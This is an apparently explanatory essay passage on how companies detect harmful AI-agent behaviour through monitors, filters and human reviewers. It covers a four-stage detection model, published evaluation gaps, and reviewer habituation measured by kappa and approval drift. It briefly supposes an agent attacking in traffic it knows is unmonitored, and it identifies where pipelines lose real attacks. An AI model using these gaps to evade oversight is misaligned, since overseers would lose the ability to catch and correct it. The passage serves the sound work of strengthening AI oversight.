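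The effort of testing is a problem for regulators as well. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that an alert includes the agent's instruction, but not that anyone reads it.

### Doing better than either one alone

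Even if an alert helps reviewers, they may still make worse decisions than the monitor would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among set options (g = −0.27), as a safety reviewer does.

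The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give results for two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design for each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

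This is mildly encouraging for alert review. If the monitor acted alone, it would treat every alert as real, so its accuracy within the queue would equal its precision. Monitor B's precision is 37.5%, which an unaided reviewer should easily beat. But this doesn't show that people would do well on long agent traces, and the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

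Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for studies and extract the results. The update covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, from the 171 results that included AI alone). Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Both of these 2026 findings come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

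### From one alert to the whole pipeline

Even a good alert can help only with the cases that reach a reviewer. The share of harmful traces that a company detects is the product of four rates, each measured on the cases left after the previous stage.

| Stage | Rate | Overall detection if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the monitor reads the trace | 0.9 | 45% |
| Monitor recall: the monitor flags it | 0.8 | 50% |
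| Filter survival: the flag reaches a reviewer | 0.7 | 58% |
| Reviewer recall: the reviewer recognizes the harm | 0.8 | 50% |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the company detects 40% of harmful traces even though no stage misses more than 30%. A perfect alert would raise this to only 50%, and the company would gain more by fixing the filter.

A company should measure how often its reviewers are right rather than guess. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an AI agent's cases a company must send to people to reach a target reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies then sent every case to a person. Human review seems most useful when a company chooses well which cases people see. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of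 LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) found that sending people only pre-flagged cases raised detection by about 15% at a false-positive rate of 0.01.

Outsiders can't calculate the product for OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, GovAI found that the two companies publish too little to show how effective their offline monitoring is, and it knew of no other company that had published anything. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard those flags. Anthropic also tested the filtering with five planted transcripts. Four survived, which is compatible with a true survival rate from about 28% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

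GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review
3. report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers escalate
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face

Multiplying the first three numbers gives the detection rate, if attacks are as likely in monitored traffic as elsewhere. That assumption would fail if an agent knew which traffic was unmonitored and attacked there. Only the third number depends on what the alert shows, and the company could report it separately for each alert design.

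The missing figures matter because people see so little of the traffic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If the automatic stages discard real attacks, reviewers are unlikely to find out.

Outside evaluators could measure the rates themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them access similar to an employee's so they can check coverage, flagging, escalation and review. It also recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

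### Warning signs in daily use

Reviewers can get worse after a successful test, and some signs of this appear in ordinary records. One sign is that a reviewer agrees with the monitor nearly 100% of the time. Only 37.5% of Monitor B's alerts are real, so a reviewer who escalates nearly all of them must be wrong about most. The same rate of agreement would be fine for a monitor with 98% precision.

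Agreement between two reviewers can be equally empty. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two reviewers each dismiss 90% of alerts, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. If both dismiss every alert, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

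A long run of dismissals is also hard to interpret when real cases are rare. At Monitor A's precision of 0.9%, a random batch of 50 alerts has a 64% chance of containing no real case, so a reviewer who dismisses all 50 may be right.

Falling review times are another warning sign, though they could also mean that reviewers are gaining skill. The company should record how long reviewers have each alert open and which steps they read, because the total time from alert to review also includes waiting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5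 hours in the later half. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, but a company that tracked only this figure might conclude that its reviewers were becoming more careful.

Yu and colleagues couldn't measure code quality, and better code would justify more approvals. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments dropped most. The researchers suggest that companies check long runs of approvals by one person and show reviewers how their own rates are changing.

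Dismissals without reasons are also worrying, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer thought about the case. Requiring a reason helps only if someone reads it, since a busy reviewer can type "benign" as fast as she can click a button. The company could reopen a random sample of dismissed cases and check whether the step the reviewer named supports her decision.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar check, in which people judge past cases with ample time and the company compares their results with what reviewers caught under their normal load. It also recommends adding cases with known errors to the queue. A reviewer who usually recognizes 80% of these cases would catch 10 or fewer out of 20 by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so if she catches only 10 of 20 in a month, the cause is probably not bad luck. The company may then need to add reviewers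 or pause some low-priority agents, because a better alert won't help much if she has too many to read.
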